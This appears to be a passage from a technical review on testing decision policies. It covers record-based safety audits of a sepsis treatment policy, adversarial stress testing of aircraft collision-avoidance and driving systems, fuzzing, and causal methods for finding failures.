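The best reason to audit from records is that they contain real cases in their real proportions, so nobody has to specify how age, illness, previous treatment and missing laboratory results occur together. Records can also contain problems that nobody thought to model, such as the advanced lung cancer that the sepsis model's variables left out. And since the audit needs no scenario generator, a generator's errors can't affect the result. *DeepEN* (2025), which evaluates a policy for feeding intensive care patients, relies on records for this reason.

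Patient records also show what doctors did in the same cases, so the policy can be compared with them. A policy that breaks a safety rule in 2% of cases may still be an improvement if doctors break it more often. This comparison is not available for patients generated by a causal model, because no doctor treated them.

Gottesman and colleagues argue that ignoring such data would be like telling clinicians to learn only from their own patients, not from colleagues. But they advise researchers to evaluate policies that stay close to what doctors already do. The AI Clinician's developers accept the same limit in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), writing that little can be inferred from importance sampling when the policy's choices differ from the doctors'.

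### Four hazards and 984,269 decisions

Rule checks avoid part of this difficulty because they examine what the policy recommends without estimating what would happen to the patient. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied such checks to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards, each a case of giving too much or too little of a drug, and looked for these hazards in 984,269 recorded decision points.

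Two of the hazards involve central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart. It is a rough guide to how much fluid is in a patient's circulation.

| Hazard | Decision points where it could arise | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
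| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, but no fluid | 661 | 356 (53.9%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, or 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, a size they found by trial and error. The retrained policy would have made 18,929, about 12% fewer than the clinicians.

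The improvement after retraining is weaker evidence than the comparison with the original policy. The penalties used the same four definitions as the audit, and the reported counts come from the training data, so the counts show that the policy learned the rules on those records. A more independent audit would use patients the policy had not trained on and include hazards left out of the reward.

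Some of the clinicians' decisions may also have been right. A patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure, and doctors may leave low blood pressure untreated in a patient who is dying. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited, but expect that some remained. The policy's count could therefore be lower partly because it failed to recognise justified exceptions.

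The off-policy estimates in the same study are hard to believe. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians 0. According to Riachi and colleagues, the AI Clinician's reward was +100 for a patient who survived and −100 for one who died. If the audit kept that scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and 0 would mean that about half of the clinicians' patients died. But in Gottesman and colleagues' sample from the same database, 21% of patients died. Festor and colleagues say the two policies' scores are not directly comparable, because the retrained policy's reward included the penalties.

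### What 661 cases can show

The original AI Clinician had a significantly lower rate of unsafe decisions than the clinicians for three hazards. The exception was untreated low blood pressure with low central venous pressure, which could arise at only one decision point in 1,489. For each hazard, Festor and colleagues compared the two rates with

z = (p_AI − p_human) / √(2p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the average of the two rates and N is the number of decision points at risk. With 661 cases and rates near 54%, the difference has to exceed about 5.4 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. For the more common form of untreated low pressure, with 29,089 cases, about 0.8 points is enough. The result for the rarest hazard is therefore compatible with no difference and with one that would matter in practice.

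These thresholds are probably too low, because a patient whose pressure stays low contributes several similar decision points, and the test treats them as independent.

An analyst could generate 10,000 simulated patients with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, vary their other features, and record what the policy recommends. This would measure the policy's rate of unsafe decisions to within about 1 percentage point, compared with about 4 points from 661 cases. But the rate would apply only to the generated mix of patients, and the analyst would have no clinicians' decisions to compare it with without asking doctors to judge a sample.

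The analyst could also find out why the policy withholds fluids. In real patients, low central venous pressure tends to come with other signs of fluid loss, such as low urine output, so the analyst can't tell from the records which sign the policy responds to. The analyst could raise the central venous pressure from 5 to 15 mmHg in otherwise identical patients and see whether the recommendation changes. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and gives everyone in a group the same advice, so the recommendation can't change unless the higher pressure moves the patient to a different group.

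These tests need a causal graph but no simulated patient, because each concerns a single recommendation. Clinicians may not want the policy to rely much on central venous pressure, which Festor and colleagues call a poor proxy for a patient's fluid level.

### The lack of a trusted patient simulator

An analyst can't tell from scenarios alone whether withholding fluids leads to organ failure, or whether the policy corrects itself at the next decision. Both questions require a model of the body that simulates the patient's response. Festor and colleagues note that there was no high-performance simulation environment for sepsis in which they could explore safety limits.

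The Pulse Physiology Engine is a candidate simulator, but Cornish and colleagues found errors in it when they applied their test to 11,677 sepsis records. They tested 1,442 hypotheses about 14 measurements, and Pulse was wrong about 10 of them for at least some groups of patients. For example, it set skin temperature too low and glucose too high. Only 2 of the 154 hypotheses about systolic blood pressure failed, but passing a test doesn't show that the simulator is right.

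Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, ran Pulse 1,280 times with different settings for patients on ventilators. Only 51.8% of the runs passed all the checks. Most of the others had not settled into a steady state, which doesn't necessarily mean the physiology was wrong. Of all the runs, 88.6% neither crashed nor produced implausible values. The study did not cover sepsis treatment or compare the results with real patients. An analyst can use it to decide which settings to avoid, but not to determine whether the remaining ones are accurate.

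An analyst could instead train a simulator on hospital records, but *Medical world models* (2026) warns that an inaccurate one can amplify bias. So for sepsis, scenarios can currently provide better evidence that a policy breaks a clinical rule than they can that breaking the rule harms patients.

### The same questions put to both methods

| Question | Audit from records | Scenarios from a causal model |
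|---|---|---|
| How often does the policy fail? | Gives a rate for the recorded cases | Gives a rate for each kind of scenario, which the analyst must combine with real frequencies |
| In which situations? | Finds situations that are common enough in the records, including unexpected ones | Can test rare situations, but only those the generator can produce |
| Because of which feature? | Shows which features accompany failures | Shows which features change the decision when the analyst sets them |

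Records are better than generated scenarios for estimating how often a policy fails, but they contain patients in the conditions that their doctors' treatment produced. If the policy had given less fluid than the doctors did on the first day, the patients would have been in different conditions on the second. A rule check on the second day's records therefore doesn't give the failure rate the policy would have in use. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, makes this point about policies in general and considers it especially important for those that differ greatly from past practice.

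The clearest advantage of scenarios over standard auditing is in finding the causes of decisions. Festor and colleagues trained a separate model to predict when clinicians would make an unsafe decision, and found that doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure. The doctors may have judged that these patients could tolerate it, or the patients may have received less attention on a busy ward. We can't tell which from the records. A similar analysis of the policy's decisions would leave the same kind of doubt, but an analyst can change one feature and run the policy again to see whether its decision changes.

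### Combined evaluations and guidance

Some recent clinical studies combine records with invented or selected cases, but their experiments test doctors who receive advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first compared an AI system's recommendations with the original treatment of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 critical care physicians to make six complex decisions.

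Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. With a less prescriptive form of advice, the figure was 42.9%. The records revealed a weakness that wasn't visible in the overall result, and the experiment showed that doctors could partly compensate for it. The experiment didn't show which features of a complex case caused the system's errors.

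The simulated ward described earlier, where Festor and colleagues tested whether doctors stop unsafe advice, also grew out of this work. Doctors who piloted its cases agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper. The advice did not come from the AI Clinician, so the results don't show how often that system gives unsafe advice.

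*PERRY* (2025) proposes ways to calculate confidence intervals for off-policy evaluation using both real and synthetic data.

Zhao orders the methods in six steps: defining the problem, checking what the data can reveal, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, trials in practice, and monitoring after launch. Stress testing includes changing the assumed patient responses and the mix of patients. In this sequence, later steps depend on earlier ones but do not replace them, so good scenario results would not make up for a poor analysis of the records.

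Some existing guidance could accommodate scenario evidence. Festor and colleagues' audit followed AMLAS, a safety-engineering method that traces each requirement for a machine-learning system back to a hazard. They suggest that such work could also help meet the premarket safety requirements in the US Food and Drug Administration's Total Product Life Cycle framework. An analyst could likewise trace each expectation for a causal test back to a hazard.

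When the evidence comes from a simulator, the developer also has to show that the simulator is credible. The engineering standard ASME V&V40 sets out how to assess credibility according to the risk involved, using factors such as the quality of the code and the form of the equations. Cornish and colleagues find a large gap between such guidelines and a test that someone could run on a real simulator, and their method is meant to help fill that gap.

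## Comparison with adversarial scenario testing

Records contain few rare events, and a causal test varies only the features that somebody thought to vary. In adversarial scenario testing, a program searches for scenarios in which the policy fails. The tester supplies a failure score F(π, x), which measures how badly policy π does in scenario x, and the program looks for the x with the highest score. For a driving policy, the score could be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. It could also rise as the car gets closer to hitting something, which helps the program rank runs that ended safely.

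Searching only for the worst outcome tends to return disasters that no driver could avoid, such as an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment. Many methods therefore also account for how likely each scenario is.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely way in which a system can fail. They treat whatever is uncertain in the environment, such as the wind or another pilot's manoeuvres, as a series of disturbances x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The simulator assigns each disturbance a likelihood p(xₜ | sₜ), given the current state sₜ. The task is then to

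maximise ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

They solve this with reinforcement learning. An adversary chooses the disturbances and receives log p(xₜ | sₜ) as its reward at each step. At the end of the run, the adversary receives a fixed bonus (zero or more) if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance d if it did not fail. The step rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total reward.

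The earlier driving policy that follows the brake light crashes when the car ahead slows with a dead bulb. This has probability 0.0002, so with no bonus the run scores ln 0.0002 ≈ −8.5. A crash caused by an oncoming car swerving into the lane, which happens once in ten million runs, scores −16.1, so the dead-bulb crash ranks higher. But an ordinary run with probability 0.8 that ends with a gap of 5 metres would score −0.2 − 5 = −5.2. This is better than either crash, so the search would return a run in which nothing goes wrong. Multiplying the miss distance by ten lowers the ordinary run's score to −50.2, below both crashes. Lee and colleagues likewise note that the gap between the bonus and the penalty has to be large enough.

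They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft come too close. The prototypes came as finished software whose internal state the researchers couldn't read, so the adversary controls the simulator through its random seeds. The search works as follows:

1. Reset the simulator to a fixed starting position.
2. At each step, choose a seed. The simulator uses it to draw the pilots' next commands, moves the aircraft, and returns the likelihood of those commands, the miss distance, and whether a near-collision has occurred.
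3. To choose the seed, count the N earlier visits to this point in the run. If fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds have been tried here (about 25 after 100 visits), try a new one. Otherwise, reuse the seed with the highest value of Q + 100√(ln N / n), where Q is the average reward that followed that seed and n is how often the search has used it. The second term favours seeds with few trials.
4. On reaching a point for the first time, pick seeds at random until the run ends.
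5. Add up the rewards and update Q for each seed chosen before that point.
6. Repeat this 2,000 times and return the sequence of seeds that earned the most.

Anyone can replay the failure by entering the same seeds. The search method can be swapped, and *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) also lists TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, as an option.

The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found 18 near-collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. The starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the search then selected the disturbances, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 near-collisions. In some of these, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and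 the system told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this defect, but the search found it without using that knowledge.

### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), the tester controls only the starting conditions and learns only whether the run failed. If failures are very rare, these results provide almost no information to guide a search for them. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict failures on data from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. Their search draws a batch of ordinary starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

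They tried it on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on a simulated human body, which failed if it fell over. The first two columns of figures are medians for five agents. The last two show how many runs are needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three.

| Task | Runs to find a failure, random starts | Runs to find a failure, with predictor | Runs to estimate the rate, random starts | Runs to estimate the rate, with predictor |
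|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

In the standing task, a tester who ran 10,000 ordinary episodes would have about a 91% chance of seeing no fall. The method reduces testing time by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of runs, because the predictor also needs training. Finding a fall took 77 hours with random starts and 76 minutes with the method (70 minutes of training and 6 of searching), which is about 61 times faster.

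The search can also estimate how often the policy fails, even though it concentrates on difficult cases. The tester weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often scenario x occurs in use and q(x) is how often the tester runs it. Suppose half of 1,000 driving tests include a slowing car with a dead brake light, which ordinarily occurs once in 5,000 runs. Each of these tests has weight (1/5,000)/(1/2) = 1/2,500. If the policy fails in all of them and no others, the estimated failure rate is 500 × (1/2,500)/1,000 = 0.02%, the true rate in ordinary traffic. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the true probability of failure from x. They use the predictor's output in place of f(x).

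Better estimates also help in choosing between policies. Of 50 saved versions of the standing agent, 36 never failed during the random tests, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among them. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as robust.

The predictor depends on earlier versions of the agent failing in ways related to the final version's failures. It works well if the final agent is just less likely to fail from each difficult start, because the search only needs the starts ranked by risk. But an agent that learns a shortcut late in training may fail where earlier versions did not. For example, if the earlier versions had not yet learned to follow brake lights, their failures would not train the predictor to rate broken brake lights as especially dangerous.

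### MDPFuzz and its replication

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) describes a general-purpose fuzzer for policies. The fuzzer begins with a pool of random starting states and runs the policy from each state and from a slightly changed copy of it. The difference in reward measures how sensitive the policy is near that state, and the fuzzer picks more sensitive states more often. It alters each state it picks, runs the policy from the altered state, and adds that state to the pool if the reward fell or if the run passed through an unusual sequence of states. The second condition is a form of coverage, which the fuzzer calculates with a statistical model of the sequences seen so far.

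Pang and colleagues ran the fuzzer with and without its coverage condition, in twelve-hour sessions on four tasks, and reported that it found more failures with the condition. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) rewrote the fuzzer, added three tasks and a comparison with random testing, and tried different settings. They confirmed that the fuzzer finds failures, but in most cases it found more without the coverage condition.

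Mazouni and colleagues also found faults in the published code. In one task, the pool filled up with the final states of earlier runs, so the altered tests started where a run had already ended. In another, about 20% of the "altered" states were unchanged. The comparison version also calculated coverage without using it, which left less time to run tests and biased the comparison in favour of MDPFuzz. Pang and colleagues told them that the settings in the code had changed after the experiments, so the published code doesn't show exactly what was run.

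The result is consistent with the Causal-Fuzzer experiments described earlier, where higher coverage did not always mean more failures. It also suggests caution about other claims in this field, because Mazouni and colleagues knew of no earlier replication study of policy testing.

### A failure score or a hypothesis

A causal query starts from a hypothesis about a feature, whereas an adversarial search needs only a failure score and a simulator with inputs it can vary, so it can find combinations of events that no expert would have proposed. Lee and colleagues report that near-collisions rarely had a single cause. In one encounter, the aircraft were turning towards each other and crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction.

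The search can combine only the disturbances that the simulator contains. In the ACAS X experiments, sensors had no noise and every pilot obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a failure caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored an instruction.

Lee and colleagues grouped the near-collisions by hand and explained them by studying the flight paths. Their explanations are hypotheses, because the cause of a failure can't be read directly from the run. An analyst could test one by replaying the run with a single factor changed. If the near-collision disappears when the pilot reacts at once but remains when the aircraft fly straighter, the pilot's delay mattered in that encounter and the turns did not.

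Causal queries can also reveal a dependence that never leads to a failure. The agent that remembered its instructions by walking along a wall always did well in an empty corridor, so a search limited to empty corridors would have found almost no failures. A policy that changes a drug dose with the patient's bed number may keep every dose within the permitted range. A test that changes only the bed number would detect this dependence, which a search for dangerous doses would miss.

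The tester can combine the two methods by using how much the policy violates an expectation as the failure score. For example, the program could search for the patient whose recommended dose changes most when only the bed number changes. Someone still has to suspect that the bed number affects the dose, but the program can then find the patients whose doses it changes.

### Whether the failures are realistic

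Critics of adversarial testing often object that it finds failures in situations that will never happen. A simulator can make any driver crash if its scenarios are adversarial enough, and working to prevent such a crash might make the policy worse in ordinary traffic. In the ACAS X tests, some near-collisions happened only when a pilot flew hard against an instruction before obeying it. Others happened only when an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another just as the two were about to pass.

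This objection applies less to likelihood-weighted search, because it returns the most likely failure it can find. If even that failure is extremely improbable, the tester has learned something useful about the system. Uesato and colleagues instead keep their scenarios realistic by drawing every starting condition from the agent's training distribution.

Both answers depend on the model of the environment. Lee and colleagues believe that the sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model indicates, because real pilots receive earlier warnings about nearby traffic that the simulator left out. Their likelihoods are probability densities, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which can help rank failures but don't show how often one will occur. Some starting positions may also be unreachable. In one encounter, the researchers could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions.

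The most likely failure is not always the most important one. Lee and colleagues do not distinguish minor failures from severe ones, whereas *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses a reward that accounts for both severity and likelihood.

A realistic failure may still have been unavoidable. Lee and colleagues partly address this by searching for encounters in which one system fails and another succeeds. They compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, in 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. ACAS X alone failed in 28 runs from 10 encounters. When they searched instead for failures of TCAS alone, they found 39 runs from 22 encounters. The failures of ACAS X showed a drawback of its later alerts, which reduce unnecessary warnings but leave less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending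 fast.

If the other system avoided the collision, the collision seems to have been avoidable. However, the two simulations share only their random seeds. Once the systems give different instructions, the same seed can make the pilots manoeuvre differently, so one system may have faced an easier encounter. An analyst could check this by giving both systems the same recorded disturbances.

### What it means to find no failure

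If a search finds no failure, either none exists or the search missed it. Lee and colleagues make this point about the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no near-collision. Formal verification, which checks a mathematical model exhaustively or by proof, can rule out failures in that model, but it is hard to apply to large systems.

The rule that n clean tests rule out failure rates above about 3/n doesn't apply either, because it requires independent draws from the conditions in which the policy will be used. A search chooses each run based on earlier ones, so 2,000 runs may be small variations on one scenario. The weighted estimates of Uesato and colleagues avoid this problem in principle. But if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous kind of starting condition as safe, the tester will rarely run it, and a limited sample will usually underestimate the failure rate.

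A causal query that finds no effect supports a more precise conclusion than an adversarial search that finds no failure. If changing the bed number leaves the dose unchanged in 1,000 independently drawn pairs of scenarios, the bed number probably affects the dose in fewer than 0.3% of such pairs. This limit applies only to the bed number. The adversarial search may have tried far more kinds of scenario, but it doesn't give a comparable limit for any of them.

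### Searches guided by a causal model

Causal knowledge can make a search more efficient. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) adds critical states from experts to adaptive stress testing. *Reasoning-Based Software Testing* (Giamattei, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) uses a causal model to predict which tests are worth running.

Researchers tested Pylot, a driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Sixteen variables described each scenario, including the type of road and the weather, and the outcome was the smallest distance to another vehicle. An algorithm learned a causal graph from 100 random tests. The testing program then picked a variable at random, used the resulting causal model to predict the outcome of setting it to each possible value, and ran the scenario with the smallest predicted distance. It updated the model with each result.

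In 20 two-hour sessions, this method found significantly more collisions than adaptive random testing and a search guided by ordinary machine learning. It nearly matched the machine-learning search's final total in half the time. Choosing a test took 1.44 seconds, or 0.34% of the time needed to run one, which implies that each run took about seven minutes. The 100 initial tests would therefore have taken around 12 hours, much longer than each two-hour session. The comparison with the machine-learning search is fair because both started from the same tests, but a tester without such data would also need to count the time needed to run them.

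The experiment doesn't show that causal reasoning produced the improvement, because the methods also differed in how they generated and selected scenarios. Giamattei and colleagues call the results preliminary. Causal-Fuzzer, from 2025, gives somewhat better evidence on whether causal reasoning helps, because it found far fewer violations when it chose at random which vehicles to change.

### CounterScene

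Several recent methods for testing driving policies generate traffic with models learned from recordings and steer that traffic towards dangerous situations. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *CounterScene* that gentle steering rarely causes a collision, while strong steering makes vehicles move implausibly. They attribute this trade-off to changing the wrong vehicles. CounterScene starts from a recorded scene that ended safely, looks for the vehicle whose behaviour kept the scene safe, and changes that behaviour.

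To choose the vehicle, the program compares the recorded path of the car under test with every other vehicle's path and finds the place where they come closest. If the paths cross, the score is

relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5).

A vehicle that crosses 1.5 seconds before or after the car at a relative speed of 10 metres per second scores 5. One that crosses with a gap of 2.5 seconds at a relative speed of 6 metres per second scores 2, so the program would choose the first. Vehicles in the same lane get a similar score that uses distance instead of time.

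A diffusion model then generates the vehicles' paths by gradually removing random noise. During this process, the program steers the chosen vehicle towards the crossing point and reduces the difference in arrival times. A driver who gave way in the recording may now pull out. The model generates the other vehicles' reactions.

Jing and colleagues compared CounterScene with five other methods on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a set of driving recordings. The table shows averages for runs of 8, 9 and 10 seconds. The last column shows how far all vehicles moved from their recorded paths, which is a rough indication of realism.

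| Method | Runs with a collision | Average distance from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| CTG | 2.0% | 2.48 m |
| CTG++ | 3.7% | 2.96 m |
| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 m |
| VAE | 13.3% | 3.09 m |
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 m |
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 m |

CounterScene caused the most collisions and stayed closest to the recordings. The abstract gives the improvement as 12.3% to 22.7% over the "strongest baseline", CCDiff, but STRIVE caused more collisions than CCDiff. The researchers generated 16 versions of each scene with every method and kept the most dangerous, so these figures are higher than a single attempt would give.

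The size of the advantage is uncertain. CCDiff's collision rate was 18% for seven-second runs, the same as CounterScene's, but only 9% for eight-second runs. A collision within seven seconds is also a collision within eight, so the two figures must come from different runs, and the results seem to vary considerably between them. The paper also gives two collision rates for CounterScene at ten seconds, 26% and 32%. On a second set of recordings, nuPlan, CCDiff caused more collisions at three and five seconds, and both methods had a collision rate of 40.2% at seven seconds. CounterScene stayed closer to the recordings throughout.

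To test whether the choice of vehicle matters, the researchers changed only how the method chose it. CounterScene's rule led to collisions in 11% of runs and a random choice in 10%, a negligible difference with 100 scenes. The average distance from the recording differed more clearly, at 0.72 metres with CounterScene's rule and 1.02 metres with a random choice. Choosing the right vehicle seems to help mainly by making the dangerous scene less artificial.

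The score is a rule about speed and position, and Jing and colleagues do not verify that the chosen vehicle was the one keeping the scene safe. An analyst could check this by changing each vehicle in turn. Jing and colleagues call their scenes counterfactual, but their method doesn't infer the noise terms of the recorded case. It takes the opening seconds from the recording and generates new behaviour from there, which is closer to an interventional analysis.

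Jing and colleagues also don't name a separate driving policy that they tested, so the collision rates measure how well CounterScene creates danger, not how well any policy copes with it. To test a policy, an analyst would let it drive the car in both the original scene and the altered one. If the policy crashes only when the other driver fails to give way, the analyst has learned that its safety depends on that driver giving way, but not yet which visible feature the policy missed.

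### Three ways to test a policy

| | Causal queries | Ordinary audits | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Does this feature change what the policy does? | How well does the policy do in ordinary cases? | Is there a scenario in which the policy fails, and which such scenario is most likely? |
| Inputs needed | A hypothesis, an expectation, and a way to change one feature validly | Recorded cases or ordinary test runs, and a reward or list of rules | A simulator, a failure score, and often a model of how likely each disturbance is |
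| Output | The size of the feature's effect on decisions or outcomes | An average score or a rate of rule violations | Particular failing scenarios that the tester can replay, and with suitable weighting a failure rate |
| Main blind spot | Features that nobody thought to change | Rare situations, and shortcuts that work in ordinary cases | Faults that don't raise the failure score, and failures that the search doesn't reach |
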